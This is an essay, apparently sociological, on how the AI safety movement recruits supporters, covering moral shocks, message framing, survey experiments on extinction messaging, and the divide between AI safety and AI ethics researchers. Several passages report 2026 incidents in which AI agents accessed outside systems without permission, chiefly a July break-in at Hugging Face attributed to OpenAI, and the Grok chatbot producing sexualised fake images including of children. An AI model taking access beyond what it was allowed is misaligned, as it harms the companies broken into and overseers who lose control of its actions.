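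Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023. He said he wanted to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. He was a very credible witness to the threat because he had helped invent the technology. But a resignation like this can frighten people without giving them anyone to be angry with. When the press implied that Hinton had left to criticise Google, he replied that the company had acted very responsibly.

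The case of Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, shows how a release could affect someone already worried about AI. He had become concerned after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and in the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI. His case counts against explaining joining by ideas alone or by capability jumps alone, since the book by itself did not move him to act, and hundreds of millions of people saw the same products without starting a protest group.

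Few people joined Meindertsma in protesting. Even in the summer of 2025, PauseAI's London protest drew only a few dozen people. The professional side of the field grew much faster, but the surge in applications to MATS came after increases in grants and jobs and much better career prospects in AI generally, as well as after ChatGPT. Monthly counts would help distinguish a jump after a release from steady growth. Even a jump would not necessarily reflect outrage, since these are applications for paid research posts.

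### The incidents of 2026

The clearest case of moral shock over AI in 2026 came early in the year, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised fake images of people, including children. The victims were identifiable, the culprit was obvious and the remedy was easy to state. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter that openly sides with AI's critics, records outrage and official investigations in many countries, after which Grok limited image creation to paying subscribers. Sky News then interviewed Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, so outrage over a harm unrelated to extinction gave a platform to a group that campaigns mainly against the development of superintelligence.

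A few weeks later, London had the biggest AI protest Britain had yet seen. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and the organisers counted 500 over the whole day. No AI accident had prompted it. The week's news was full of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the protesters the reporter asked about it had not been following it. They talked about extinction, jobs, the theft of artists' work and data centres' water use.

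The London protest probably grew mainly because of better organisation. PauseAI already had an active London chapter and had gained a partner, Pull the Plug, which started at the end of 2025 to campaign for citizens' assemblies on AI. One of Pull the Plug's founders had also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, so she knew how to get people to a march. The Grok scandal may have helped as well, although the protesters' stated concerns were much broader.

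The July attack on Hugging Face was the best known of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents accessed outside systems without permission. It met three of the conditions well, because it made the news, turned a hypothetical danger into a break-in at a real company, and was plainly OpenAI's responsibility. Opportunities to act were very uneven. AI company employees could sign a letter and members of Congress could call in Nate Soares, but most other people could do little beyond marching, and few did so in London that November.

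Several things may explain why so few people marched. The direct victim was a company that most people had never heard of, and a network intrusion produces no image comparable to a photograph of a suffering animal. By November, AI industry leaders had also been calling for slower development for two months. Their apparent agreement with the protesters may have made it harder to gather a crowd against them. The Dutch government had a similar effect in 1986 when it postponed its decision on new power stations. However, the February and November crowd figures are rough and come only from London, so they can rule out a German-style surge there but not a modest rise.

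An autonomous weapon that killed civilians by mistake might do more to bring people into the movement, because there would be visible victims and a government to hold responsible. Social Change Lab found that, of the AI issues it studied, autonomous weapons were the most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer.

### Changing minds without an incident

People can also change their minds about AI without being outraged. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him using counterarguments collected from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys from before and after the event, with answers matched for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Respondents estimated the probability that future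 AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because respondents chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. About a third of respondents raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest did not change them. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, with 9 of 15 raising them and none lowering them. None of the 10 people who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because it was already close to 100%.

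Respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. They were far from typical, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Still, the experiment shows that roughly an hour of argument, with no accident or new product, can change some newcomers' views. It did not measure whether anyone went on to join a group, give money or change jobs.

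Before the talk, people who had heard little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as people who knew them well. The title may have attracted only people who were already worried. Or the newcomers may have become worried from using AI or following the news. If so, progress in AI had prepared this audience for Soares's arguments, and the talk gave them a reason for the worry they already felt.

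### Cause or release?

Most of the evidence suggests that AI shocks trigger growth that earlier work made possible. The Future of Life Institute was ready to organise the pause letter, and MIRI had spent more than two decades developing the explanation that Soares gave in Washington. Campos and Schiff similarly argue that the field's presence in leading AI companies and policy discussions laid the ground for its move from niche to mainstream in the 2020s, after generative AI became popular. Without the two institutes, people would probably still have responded to ChatGPT by worrying about jobs and cheating at school, but far fewer would have heard that AI might kill everyone.

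But shocks also create new organisations. The four groups around Three Mile Island formed because of the accident, and two of them drew less on established networks. PauseAI formed after GPT-4, and less than three years later it helped organise the largest AI protest Britain had seen. So even a shock that moves only a few committed people to act can produce an organisation that is ready for the next one. Scholars understand this process less well than the initial outburst. *Moral Shocks and (De) mobilization*, a study of the Palestinian liberation movement, notes that the links between shocks and their outcomes remain under-theorised.

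Progress in AI explains the timing better than the other two claims do. Bostrom's arguments were nine years old when Meindertsma founded PauseAI, and no large new grant explains why members of Congress wanted to see Soares in the autumn of 2026. Progress can also persuade people without shocking them, as it persuaded Krueger's colleagues before ChatGPT. But progress cannot explain why so few of the people who saw the same products and incidents acted, or why those who did so often came from groups that already had an explanation of why AI was dangerous.

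Organisers could learn more by asking marchers what brought them there and whom they already knew in the movement, which is what Jasper and Poulsen wanted to know about their protesters. If many who joined after July 2026 cite the Hugging Face attack as their reason and had no friends in AI safety, the attack drew in strangers, and the capability claim is stronger than the turnout in London suggests. If most had read the arguments years earlier or came with a friend, the attack mainly gave existing sympathisers a reason to turn up.

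## Framing: how the problem is described to win support

Sociologists call an account of what an event means a frame, a term they took from Erving Goffman. People could describe the Hugging Face break-in as a lapse in network security, as one company's recklessness, or as an early sign of machines that nobody will be able to control, and each description calls for a different response. A marcher who says she came because of the attack has already accepted someone's account of what it meant.

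### What a frame has to do

The American sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford set out three tasks for a movement's frame in *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization* (1988). Diagnosis identifies a problem and who or what is to blame. Prognosis proposes a remedy. Motivation, the call to act, gives people a reason to join in, since someone can accept the diagnosis and the remedy and still not take part. They expected movements that did all three well to mobilise more people.

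Persuading people to act is hard for any movement that warns of catastrophe. Benford, who studied nuclear disarmament groups in Texas in the 1980s, reported in 1993 that dwelling on how terrible and how near a nuclear war was could undermine the activists' message that ordinary people could prevent one.

Snow and Benford called a frame's power to persuade a particular audience its resonance. Their later review, *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), attributes resonance partly to credibility. A frame's credibility depends on whether the movement's claims agree with one another and with its behaviour, whether the audience can see evidence for them, and whether it trusts the speaker. Resonance also depends on whether the frame reflects values important to the audience, matches its everyday experience and fits stories it already knows. The message that AI could cause human extinction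 has a consistency problem, because some of the best-known people warning about advanced AI run the companies building it.

### Four ways to reach an audience

In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), Snow, Benford and two colleagues described four ways the outlooks of a movement and a potential recruit can come to match.

Bridging connects a movement with people who already share its view of the problem but have no contact with it. The classic method is a letter to the subscribers of a like-minded magazine. AI safety groups do something similar when they mention AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons, which appeals to people who already believe technology could cause a global disaster.

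Amplification makes an existing belief or value vivid enough to act on. Many people feel vaguely uneasy about AI, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* turns that unease into a definite claim about what would cause a disaster and how bad it would be.

In frame extension, a movement takes up concerns that matter to potential recruits but are incidental to its own aim. PauseAI did this in February 2026 when it marched with Pull the Plug over a mix of complaints.

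Frame transformation is necessary when a movement's view clashes with what people believe, so that they have to see something familiar in a new way. The Singularity Institute's staff went through this when they turned from hastening AGI to warning against it. LessWrong later led many readers through a similar change with essays on reasoning that prepared them for conclusions most people would dismiss. Because this takes a long time, it suited a field that needed a few hundred researchers much better than it suits a campaign that needs millions of voters.

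### The field's main frames

| Frame | What is wrong, and who is to blame | Remedy | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend; no culprit | Research | Researchers and students |
| Extinction | Companies are racing to build systems that nobody can control | A pause, then a treaty | Everyone, though few have any influence over a treaty |
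| National security and China | Dangerous capabilities could reach hostile states or terrorists | Government testing, export controls, tighter security | Officials |
| Jobs and children | Companies profit from products that replace workers and harm the young | Liability, safety tests, limits on products for children | Workers, parents, voters |

The alignment frame works best on researchers. It gave them problems to solve without accusing anyone, which helped *Concrete Problems* gain acceptance in the discipline, but it gives everyone else nothing to do.

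The extinction frame offers a clear remedy, the pause and treaty that PauseAI demands. According to da Rui and Fournes, the group believes nobody should build superintelligent systems until people know how to keep them safe and under control. The frame is weakest in its call to action, because a volunteer in London can do little to bring about such a treaty.

The national security frame is well received by officials and conservatives, but people who accept its diagnosis can draw opposite conclusions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American participants reacted to messages as they heard them. Conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, obtaining advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of these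 men favoured a binding international agreement, but the same fear could just as easily lead someone to demand that America build AI faster.

The jobs and children frame has obvious victims and culprits. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. A weakness of the frame is that people in the paper's focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

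### The 2023 statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its statement on 30 May 2023. The statement is one sentence long, with a four-sentence introduction, and does much less than a complete frame should.

The statement's introduction first says that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public are discussing a broad range of urgent risks from AI. This concession lets people sign without dismissing other harms, which mattered to anyone aware of the split with AI ethics. The introduction then says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, which is a social obstacle. It says the statement aims to overcome this obstacle, open up discussion, and make widely known how many experts and public figures take these risks seriously. The only action it encourages is speaking openly.

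The statement opens with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". "Mitigating" means reducing, so the word commits nobody to stopping anything. The phrase leaves out how extinction would happen, so it covers a terrorist's engineered virus as well as a system that escapes control, and it assigns no blame. Mitigating this risk "should be a global priority", but the statement doesn't specify who should act or what they should do. It places the risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". This is bridging, and it also suggests a remedy, since governments have international bodies for both. Readers can think of nuclear arms control if they want a treaty, or of vaccines if they prefer research.

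The statement names a danger and a priority but proposes no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times that a long list of possible measures would have diluted the message. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, professors in China, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The lack of a proposed remedy probably explains much of this range. The heads of those three companies had not signed the pause letter two months earlier, which would have required them to stop work. When a Californian bill proposed a specific remedy in 2024, requiring safety measures for the largest models, Hinton and Bengio supported it and OpenAI opposed it.

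Other factors contributed, however. Hinton also didn't sign the pause letter, and gave two reasons. He objected to the remedy, because he thought a halt in America would be pointless if China carried on, but he also hadn't wanted to criticise Google or its competitors before he resigned. His resignation and the publicity around it came between the two documents and may have made signing the second easier for others. Many academics, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed both, so the letter's demand did not put them off.

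People with very different views can agree with such a mild sentence. Before Soares's Harvard talk, nearly all the respondents agreed with a proposition in almost the same words, though their estimates of the danger varied widely. The statement also did little to raise public interest in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement appeared, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose amid news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blamed a chatbot for his suicide. Google reports searches relative to the largest spike on the chart, so a term can look negligible next to a sensational story. The researchers call search data a limited measure of public concern.

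### Two tests of the extinction message

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people online, using demographic quotas, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

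The jobs theme scored highest on average. The children theme also did very well, and its messages varied least in score. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. The other two messages on that theme averaged about zero, so people chose them as best and worst almost equally often. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can change a theme's rank.

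This design cannot measure how much a message increases action. Respondents had to rank messages, and there was no control group that saw none of them, so the rankings don't show whether any message persuaded people. Respondents also didn't have to sign or send anything. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on messages about AI.

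Social Change Lab's trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. The Lab recruited 3,467 British adults and preregistered the study, recording its plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants read randomly assigned arguments from a set of 11, about subjects such as environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The Lab then measured their willingness to act and gave them a real petition for AI regulation, which over a quarter signed.

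On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest. *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026), the Lab's summary of the trial, ranks the arguments without giving margins of error. If the Lab divided its sample evenly, about 315 people read each argument, and the percentage for each argument would have a margin of error of about five points. Differences between neighbouring places in the ranking therefore mean little. The gap between the top and the bottom is probably real, but the index may make a moderate difference look large if the Lab scaled it to the highest score, as the round 100 suggests.

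Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety, which agrees with what Goodwin and Jasper wrote about dread and anger. But the Lab randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so the association may arise because people already inclined to protest get angry more easily.

The two studies had similar results on extinction but different results on jobs. They used different methods in different countries, and the American study didn't test a message about the environment, so it could not have found what the British one did. Both studies also come from organisations with a stake in the subject. Trippenbach and his co-author Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public awareness of AI risks. Social Change Lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data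 centres and AI. The British trial was preregistered, which offers some protection against bias, but the American paper mentions no preregistration.

A larger study suggests treating what people say they will do with caution. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that automation and AI would be bad for workers, others read an optimistic or a balanced statement, and a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. But the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and overall the statements made people less inclined to mobilise. Almost 43% of the sample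 said they would sign a petition, and about 3% went on to do so on the website. A message about jobs may therefore increase support for political intervention without leading people to do much about it.

### The case for saying it anyway

Advocates who lead with extinction have several replies. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that listeners respond to the speaker's own attitude, so raising the danger apologetically makes it sound marginal, and that plain statements have been received better than people in the field expect. Soares has a book to defend, but members of Congress sought him out in Washington, which is some evidence that plain speaking works with lawmakers. ControlAI has also used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A politician who has listened to a briefing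 is in a very different position from a survey respondent who has read a single sentence.

The idea that people shrink from thoughts of death also faces a historical objection. In June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to demand nuclear disarmament, even though nuclear war was about as deadly a threat as any could be. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it attributes people's reluctance to a lack of experience rather than to an aversion to thinking about death. If lack of experience is the main obstacle, a real incident should make the extinction message more persuasive.

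Engagious's tests offer some evidence that it does. In late July 2026 the firm told separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and reported a sizeable persuasive effect. Respondents who might earlier have thought the warnings far-fetched began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Benford and Snow's terms, the firm had switched from relying on trust in the speakers to relying on evidence and a familiar story.

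The attack had alarmed people in the industry and in Washington, but most of these respondents had not heard of it before, which helps to explain why it brought so few people onto the streets. Engagious's summary gives no scores or group sizes. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the attack may not explain all of the improvement. The script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children and reached catastrophe only later, so the test is better evidence for including the extinction message than for leading with it.

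Smaller studies also suggest that the argument can persuade people in a few minutes. In a pilot that Noah Wilson reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent about three minutes reading an article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People tend to exaggerate how much an article has changed their minds, so these figures are probably too high. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence. In its experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. This counters the complaint that talk of extinction distracts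 from other problems, though it doesn't show that such talk leads to action.

None of the surveys can measure the effect that mattered most to the field's early growth, which was persuading a few people to change careers. A message that persuaded one reader in 10,000 to do so and left nearly everyone else unmoved would look like a failure in a sample of 1,063 or 3,467. Yet a few million readers would yield several hundred recruits, enough to staff a large part of the field. Trippenbach and colleagues note in a footnote that people already in AI safety seem unusually able to engage with messages about death. The extinction frame selected those people, so campaigners who were moved by it are poor judges of how it affects everyone else. Surveys of the general public are a poor guide to whether it can still recruit researchers.

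### When new allies want something else

Campaigners who turn from extinction to data centres would gain allies who are good at winning. More than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined the American coalition against data centres, and Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent its council over 96,000 emails. As the Waging Nonviolence article points out, every data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and depends on elected officials who can refuse. This gives campaigners practical ways to act that the extinction frame lacks.

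However, a company can often satisfy these allies without making AI safer. Campaigners in Uruguay went to court in 2022 and learned that a planned Google data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. The project went ahead after Google agreed to make it smaller and to stop using water for cooling. This was a victory for people worried about drought, but it did nothing to address concerns about superintelligence. A company can also build its data centre elsewhere. Parents may be content with an age limit on chatbots, and workers with compensation.

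Benford and Snow noted that frame extension often causes disputes within movements over purity and purpose. PauseAI Australia already has a mild form of this problem, as many of its recruits care more about other complaints. If those recruits come to run the chapter, it may well grow but work on something else.

Trippenbach and colleagues favour beginning with everyday harms and hope for what they call spillover, in which campaigns about these harms also help against catastrophic risks. Public anger over a suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would reduce catastrophic risks too. They compare this with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". But they warn that campaigns could provoke an organised backlash from companies,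 or stall at shallow measures, such as parental controls, that pacify the public. Spillover would depend on campaigners deliberately connecting each case to the need for wider rules.

Engagious found, encouragingly for this strategy, that its respondents supported six policies that might prevent a catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about one. Those who did not worry may not fight very hard for these measures, however, and some conservatives accepted government regulation only grudgingly.

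A group that cares mainly about extinction but talks mainly about water also invites the accusation Nirit Weiss-Blatt made against effective altruism, that it recruits people for one cause to serve another. Campaigners can avoid this by being open about all their concerns and saying which they think is the most serious, as the Engagious script more or less does. A message that hides the main concern might do well in a focus group but lose support once newspapers report what the group cares about most.

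### Does framing favour the ideas claim?

Framing research supports the part of the ideas claim that says descriptions matter, since people who read different accounts of the same technology wanted different things afterwards. It doesn't support the assumption that the best argument wins. Benford and Snow were explicit that a frame needs only to seem credible to its audience, whether or not its claims are accurate. Similarly, in a message test, a false claim about data centres would probably score higher than a true one about superintelligence if it made people angrier.

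Money also affects which descriptions people hear. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to study what mobilises people on AI. Of this, $13,175 would recruit about 1,600 participants, and most of the rest would pay one researcher for six months. That is cheap by the standards of AI safety, though it is roughly a tenth of PauseAI's total budget over three years. Repeating a message until the public remembers it costs far more, and the Future of Life Institute has spent millions on paid media. Donors therefore have more power over which frame people hear often than over which one persuades them.

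The extinction message's low scores give the ideas claim some support. They suggest that its advocates did not choose it for its popularity, and that the people it persuaded were not simply following fashion. But the message appealed to a narrow audience that liked abstract arguments, and a few members of that audience were very rich. With a different audience, the same argument might have attracted readers but no funding.

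If AI safety groups use the survey results and switch to campaigning about data centres and children, rapid growth would be weak evidence that people accept the older arguments. Organisers could check by asking new members whether they would stay if the local data centre stopped using the town's water.

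## Collective identity and the drawing of boundaries

Someone who joins a campaign because a data centre uses her town's water, and who would stay after it stopped, probably feels that she belongs with the other members as well as agreeing with them. Sociologists call this sense of "we" a collective identity. It also affects whom members trust. People in AI safety have been close to the companies they worry about and distant from many of the other researchers who criticise those companies, and neither money nor the strength of the arguments obviously explains this.

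### What makes a "we"

The Italian sociologist Alberto Melucci introduced the concept of collective identity to research on movements in the late 1980s. In *The Process of Collective Identity*, he described it as something members build by dealing with one another. They develop a shared understanding of their aims, methods and field of action, have active relationships, and invest enough emotion to feel part of a larger whole. Diani includes a shared identity in his definition of a movement, and adds that it gives meaning to protests that would otherwise seem unconnected.

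In a 2001 review, Francesca Polletta and James Jasper distinguished collective identity from ideology and self-interest. Collective identity brings warm feelings towards fellow members, whereas a person can hold an ideology without caring about anyone else who holds it. Self-interest means weighing up what one stands to gain. An engineer who accepts Bostrom's argument and never thinks about it again has the ideology. A graduate who takes a safety fellowship to improve his CV is acting out of self-interest. Someone who turns down a better-paid job because her friends in the field would be disappointed in her is acting on a collective identity.

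*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) treats the line between science and other pursuits, which philosophers had long tried to define, as a practical matter for scientists. Scientists who can persuade the public that a rival is a pseudoscientist keep authority and jobs for themselves, and a clear line between research and politics protects them from interference. Gieryn called drawing such lines boundary-work. Political groups do it too, and like scientists they tend to do it when they have something to gain or lose.

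### Vocabulary, forums and friends

Many of the people who first worried about AI were transhumanists, who welcome the prospect of a "post-human" future. Much of that circle turned into the rationalist community in the late 2000s, which effective altruism increasingly influenced during the 2010s. According to Campos and Schiff, the rationalists shared LessWrong, Yudkowsky's essays there (known as the Sequences), a respect for uncomfortable truths, high standards for discussion and a liking for settling moral questions by calculation.

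A shared vocabulary let members recognise one another. Someone who uses the word "corrigibility" correctly has almost certainly read what other members have read, or knows somebody who has. The AI Alignment Forum's vetting of new authors strengthened the group's boundaries, and so did shared homes like the one where Karnofsky lived with Amodei and Christiano.

This identity survived a serious disagreement. From 2015 the field's new leaders, including those three, thought making AI safe was less difficult than MIRI believed, and expected AI to improve gradually instead of in one sudden leap. Both sides still argued in the same way. Critics and defenders of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI all asked what would have happened without it, which effective altruists call its counterfactual impact. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the community, closed one of its core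 programmes partly because it might have helped to speed up AI. Few organisations would close a programme for that reason. By Melucci's criteria, the members had relationships, emotional investment and a common aim, though they never agreed on methods.

Many people in AI safety still don't think of themselves as belonging to a movement, or at least not to one that protests. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathises with the safety side, recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that for years even talk of slowing AI down was close to taboo because people feared looking like Luddites.

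Professional caution probably contributes too. A researcher's authority depends partly on seeming impartial, so Gieryn's argument suggests that she will keep her work apart from campaigning. Activists also reject some labels. When Transformer grouped several organisations as anti-AI, PauseAI objected that most of its members considered themselves techno-optimists.

### The divide from AI ethics

Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. When Hinton left the company in 2023 to warn about AI, some of her colleagues in AI ethics asked why he had not reacted the same way to her departure. By then Gebru had founded an institute to study the harms of AI and wanted to start a "slow AI" movement. Yet she and others severely criticised the pause letter that spring for emphasising extinction. Campos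 and Schiff describe both episodes and think they hardened the division.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that the AI ethics and AI safety camps make about each other, and warns that both camps are partly caricatures. People in AI ethics object that the safety side assigns probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and takes money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. They also say that safety researchers are mostly well-off, highly educated white men who worry about extinction because little else would harm them. Some trace the whole safety outlook to eugenics.

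Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the danger with insults instead of arguments, for example by calling large language models "spicy autocorrect". To them, working only on bias in systems that could kill everyone is like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Another complaint, from an engineering standpoint, is that a call for justice is hard to turn into instructions for building a model.

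Bristow and colleagues trace the dispute between the safety and ethics sides to several sources. The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Their values also differ, since the safety side mostly wants to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. They also come from different academic cultures. But both sides distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility, blame competition and weak accountability for much of the harm, and support many of the same regulations. One might expect them to work together at least on those regulations.

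AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly don't write papers together. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9.5% some of each. They then built a network by linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with just one paper.

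| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations that stayed within one camp | 83.1% | About half, if researchers had ignored camps when choosing co-authors |
| Shortest chains of co-authors between the camps that ran through the best-connected 1% of researchers | 58.0% | 52.9% with the labels "safety" and "ethics" shuffled at random |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% with shuffled labels |
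| Pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% with shuffled labels |

The first measure is the strongest evidence of separation. (The "about half" comparison is calculated from the published percentages.) Even so, 51% of the researchers in the network had used keywords from both sides. The published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves these people out or assigns each of them to a camp, so the 83.1% figure is little help in understanding those in the middle. Any two specialisms would also show some separation, because people write papers with colleagues who study the same thing. Applying the same measure to, say, computer vision and language processing would show whether this gap is unusual.

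Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few well-connected people. That is true, but shuffling the labels gives nearly the same result, so the pattern mostly reflects how researchers in general are connected. The last measure shows a real but modest gap.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with a narrow definition of safety that centres on highly capable systems. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213. Harm to people or social groups appeared in 11% of safety abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

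Silva and Oduro argue that the line between a catastrophe and mere bias depends on who suffers, not how severe the harm is. They acknowledge that part of their result follows automatically from their definitions, which put most work on bias in the ethics category. But they also checked which words each abstract used for racial harm, whatever its category. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, three described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others concerned safety tools, such as filters for toxic language that penalise speakers of African American English. This resembles what Gieryn described, because the definition of safety helps determine which harms companies must test for. Of the company safety frameworks Silva and Oduro discuss, only Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination.

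In the same data, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects closest to the field's public warnings. The count leaves out company websites and LessWrong, where much of that work appears. Still, the result supports Krueger's recollection that the version of safety that entered machine learning dropped the concern with extinction risk.

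### Does safety crowd ethics out?

Häggström expected the safety and ethics camps to tell each other to be quiet, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Safety researchers rarely objected to ethics research itself. He blames this partly on his opponents' psychology, which he admits is speculation. A simpler explanation is that the camp with richer donors has less reason to ask its rival to be quiet. Häggström also complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres quoted Hinton ranking extinction above bias but cut off the end of his sentence, where he said that bias also needs urgent attention. Silva and Oduro cut the quotation in the same place two years later.

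The complaint that AI safety crowds out AI ethics can be tested, and so far the evidence is against it. Häggström cites a review of 2023 which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after that spring's open letters, and an experiment in which reading about AI safety increased people's support for dealing with ethical problems. Hoes and Gilardi's larger experiments also found no distraction. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics kept between 5% and 7% of papers every year while safety grew, but the ethics share at the general machine-learning and language conferences fell to 4.2% in 2025. Häggström concedes that his evidence is not conclusive, since too much else changed in 2023 to credit the letters with the gains.

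*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways of handling the dispute. The camps can try to discredit each other, refuse to discuss their differences, share conferences while talking past one another, or look for joint work while being frank about what they cannot reconcile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last, which they call critical bridging, and suggest starting with problems that both camps already study. In 3,550 papers, divided almost equally between the camps, they found shared concern about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller propose something similar, including a test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated groups fairly.

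Shared problems are a sensible place to start because working on them doesn't require anyone to change sides. But the camps already shared these problems and still stayed apart, and Roytburg and Miller themselves conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. A joint benchmark would help mainly by getting people to work together long enough to trust one another. Researchers who think the other camp's founding ideas are racist, or that its members are reckless about human survival, may not work together that long.

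### Friends in the AI companies

Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that AI safety formed a coalition with the industry whose products it fears and failed to form one with AI ethics. They borrow a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked readers to imagine environmental activists and oil executives as close friends. To explain the coalition, they take four conditions from a 2017 review of research on movement coalitions by Van Dyke and Amos:

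- social ties, especially through people or groups that act as bridges
- a shared ideology and culture
- political opportunities
- money and staff to spend on building the coalition

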